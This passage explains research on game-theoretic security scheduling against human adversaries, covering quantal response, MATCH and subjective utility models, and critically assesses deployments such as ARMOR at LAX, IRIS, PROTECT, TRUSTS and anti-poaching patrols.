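Paruchuri and colleagues' small game with rows a and b shows the effect. A perfect attacker there plays column d, the better one for the defender, until she plays a more than 2/3 of the time. With λ = 3, her payoffs are:

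| Probability of a | Chance that he plays d | Her payoff | Her payoff against a perfect attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 3.00 | 3 |
| 0.36 | 94% | 3.24 | 3.36 |
| 0.6 | 65% | 2.89 | 3.6 |
| 2/3 | 50% | 2.67 | 3.67 |
| 1 | 5% | 2.09 | 2 |

She should now stop at about 0.36 rather than go right up to the boundary at 2/3, because each step towards the boundary reduces his loss from a mistake and so makes a mistake more likely. Her payoff also has a second, much lower peak at x = 1. A search that started at 0.99 would climb to 1 and stop there, missing the payoff of 3.24 available elsewhere.

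Yang and colleagues therefore started a local search from 300 random points and kept the best result. This usually works on small games, but it doesn't guarantee the best schedule, as solving a linear program would. Estimating λ is easier, because the likelihood of the observed choices has a single peak. Data from the earlier pirate game gave λ = 0.76, and a preliminary trial with 80 people gave 0.55.

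The researchers tested schedules for both values and for a variant of the model. All three did significantly better than maximin in all seven payoff tables, better than DOBSS in six and better than COBRA in five. None of the older methods did significantly better than these schedules in any table.

Quantal response still describes people imperfectly. Since DOBSS had made the eight gates almost equally attractive, the model predicts that players would spread evenly over them and that the defender would average −0.8. She averaged −1.6, because many players preferred the gate with the least protection. The variant gives extra weight to that gate. In a test with 80 players on four new payoff tables, it did significantly better than the ordinary model on the two tables where the defender would lose a lot from an attack on the least protected gate, and about the same on the other two.

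### Limiting the damage without predicting the attacker

A fitted model's accuracy depends on its data, and a defender against terrorism has few attacks to learn from. Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, argued against using such models. They objected that quantal response depends critically on λ and is slow to solve, and that COBRA gives no protection if the attacker deviates beyond its cut-off.

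Their method, MATCH, limits how much the defender can lose when the attacker departs from his best response. If he gives up 2 points by choosing another target, she may lose at most 2β points compared with what she expected. The researchers set β to 1. This would rule out DOBSS's schedule for the eight gates, under which an attacker who moves from gate 6 to gate 8 gives up almost nothing while the defender loses 6.7 points. A MATCH schedule must either protect gate 8 better or accept a lower expected payoff for the defender at gate 6. The condition is linear, so the problem remains a mixed-integer linear program.

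The full-length paper, *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2012), compared MATCH with quantal response on over 100 payoff tables. MATCH did as well or better in more than 90 per cent of the settings. It kept its lead even when the researchers had plenty of data for re-estimating λ, although they had not tuned β.

Another compromise, monotonic maximin, assumes only that a target with a higher payoff attracts at least as many attacks as one with a lower payoff. The defender then plans for the worst behaviour that fits this assumption. She doesn't have to estimate λ but can still give unattractive targets less protection than maximin would.

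### What attracts people to a target

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, defended behavioural models by changing what the attacker cares about. They kept the quantal response formula but replaced the expected payoff with a score, called *subjective utility*:

−9.85 × (probability of a guard) + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty.

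The penalty is a negative number, so a larger one lowers the score. The three weights came from 33 people who played ten games. The score adds the probability to the payoffs instead of multiplying them, which captures the attraction of weakly protected targets. Raising the chance of a guard by ten percentage points lowers the score as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 points. At gate 8, that increase would lower the true expected payoff by only half a point.

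In a statistical test on 100 other payoff tables, the players' choices were consistent with the new model in 51 per cent of cases and with ordinary quantal response in 8 per cent. For DOBSS's schedule with the eight gates, the new model predicts that 46 per cent of players would choose gate 8 and 2 per cent would choose gate 6. The actual figures were 36 and 23 per cent. Many of the players who chose gate 6 may have calculated expected payoffs after all.

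Nguyen and colleagues then compared MATCH with schedules based on subjective utility. In total, 547 people played 11,102 games. Each row of the table covers 22 payoff tables, and only statistically significant differences count as wins.

| Players and game | Subjective utility better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| The same, with an improved MATCH | 5 | 14 | 3 |
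| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Mechanical Turk, 24 targets | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| The same, with new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The improved version of MATCH measures the attacker's losses in subjective utility and uses a tuned β, which removed most of the behavioural model's lead. A good description of what attracts people therefore seems to matter more than whether the defender uses it to predict attacks or to limit her losses. However, the improved MATCH now relies on a behavioural model too, because the researchers used the fitted model to tune β.

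The experts were 27 current or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. They played more rationally than the Mechanical Turk workers, with an estimated λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77. Even so, DOBSS did worse against them than the subjective-utility schedule in all 22 payoff tables, and significantly worse in 19. MATCH came much closer to that schedule's performance. The subjective-utility model's weights had been fitted to ordinary players, so it lost part of its advantage against the experts. With 24 targets, re-estimating the weights from 388 new choices restored the advantage.

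These experiments are better evidence of how people in general behave than of how terrorists do. The players risked cents, while a real attacker may spend months planning and risk his life. The defender also knew the players' payoffs exactly, because the researchers had set them. In practice an official has to guess what an attacker values, and errors in that guess may matter as much as any mistake the attacker makes.

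### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

ARMOR, the scheduling program at Los Angeles International Airport (LAX), uses DOBSS. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) reports that ARMOR's checkpoints inspected 285,589 vehicles between August 2007 and January 2009. Officers found 4 drug-related offences at checkpoints in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008. In January 2009, they found firearms on six days, including 16 handguns in one case.

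There was no control group, and the number of checkpoints changed over the period, so the police may have found more because they searched more. The number of offences found is also an ambiguous measure of success, because an effective schedule could raise it by catching more smugglers or lower it by deterring them. Drug offences are also weak evidence about terrorist attacks, which are too rare at any one airport for a count to be useful.

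Jain and colleagues rejected a long trial that would alternate between the old and new schedules, because passenger numbers, the economy and the attackers themselves would have to stay the same for six months to a year. An attacker who watched for weeks would also see a mixture of the two schedules, so his behaviour wouldn't show how he would respond to either one alone.

They used simulations instead. With three dog units, the computed schedule gave the defender an average of 1.11 points over four games, while a schedule that treated all terminals alike gave her −1.47 even with six units. But the simulated attacker was perfectly rational and broke ties in her favour, the assumption that had failed with the eight gates. This assumption inflates the computed schedule's score, because that schedule is designed to make several targets equally attractive.

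Before ARMOR, the police rotated the checkpoints with some random changes but never used the same road on two consecutive days. Anyone who saw a checkpoint one day could therefore predict that the road would be clear the next. This weakness is stronger evidence for ARMOR because attackers could exploit it without careful calculation. A random schedule removes the pattern whether or not attackers are rational.

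Airport officials praised the system, and outside transport security experts who reviewed it called it a key part of the airport's defences. Officers could alter its schedules but chose not to. This is evidence that ARMOR was useful to the police, who no longer had to write schedules by hand, but it doesn't show how many attacks the system prevented.

### Air marshals and the Coast Guard

IRIS schedules American air marshals. At the airport, officials could enter four payoffs for each terminal by hand. Tsai, Rathi and colleagues explain in *IRIS* that nobody could do this for tens of thousands of flights a day, so the system calculates the payoffs from features of each flight, such as its route and number of passengers.

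The Federal Air Marshal Service began using IRIS on some international flights in October 2009, after an internal review found that it met the service's requirements. The service did not disclose what the review measured or what it compared IRIS with. In simulations with a week of real flights and invented payoffs, treating all 2,571 flights in one region alike gave the defender 81 per cent of the payoff from the computed schedule.

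*Game Theory for Security*, by Tambe, Jain and colleagues, describes these systems as of about 2012, when ARMOR and IRIS were both in use, so it doesn't show which are still running today. The scale of IRIS is also somewhat uncertain. Tambe and colleagues report that IRIS used the solver ASPEN for thousands of flights a day, but Sinha and colleagues later put ASPEN's limit at about 200.

The Coast Guard began using PROTECT to schedule patrol boats in Boston in April 2011 and later in New York. Unlike ARMOR and IRIS, PROTECT plans for an attacker who follows quantal response, so the laboratory work was in use within a few years. The evaluation compared PROTECT's patrols with human-written schedules, and a team of mock attackers examined the port's defences. Such a team can notice predictable gaps that a simulation leaves out, but its members know they are in an exercise. Neither method measures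 whether real attackers changed their plans.

### Fare dodgers and poachers

Some offences, such as fare evasion, are common enough to measure. The Los Angeles Metro, which had about 300,000 riders a day and many stations without barriers, lost an estimated $5.6 million a year to fare evasion. TRUSTS, a program for scheduling ticket inspections, treats riders as followers who learn how likely an inspection is before deciding whether to pay. If a ticket cost $2 and the fine were $200, a rider who cared only about money would buy a ticket once the chance of inspection passed 1 per cent.

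According to Tambe and colleagues, the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department tested TRUSTS by running its patrols and measuring the revenue recovered. Revenue is a better measure than airport arrests because it comes in frequently and is close to what the program maximises, ticket sales plus fines. Fines alone would be misleading, since they fall when inspections persuade people to pay. A convincing trial would also need to compare TRUSTS with other inspection schedules on similar lines or days, because ridership changes from week to week.

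Poachers also attack repeatedly, and rangers find snares and carcasses throughout the year, so researchers can fit models of poachers' behaviour to field data instead of data from volunteers. These models have been useful in tests on data from a wildlife park. But rangers mostly find snares where they patrol, so an area with no recorded poaching may not have been checked. Better predictions also don't prove that patrols reduce poaching, because poachers may move elsewhere when the patrols change. To measure the patrols' effect, a park would have to assign patrol plans to different areas at random and count the snares in all of them with equal effort.
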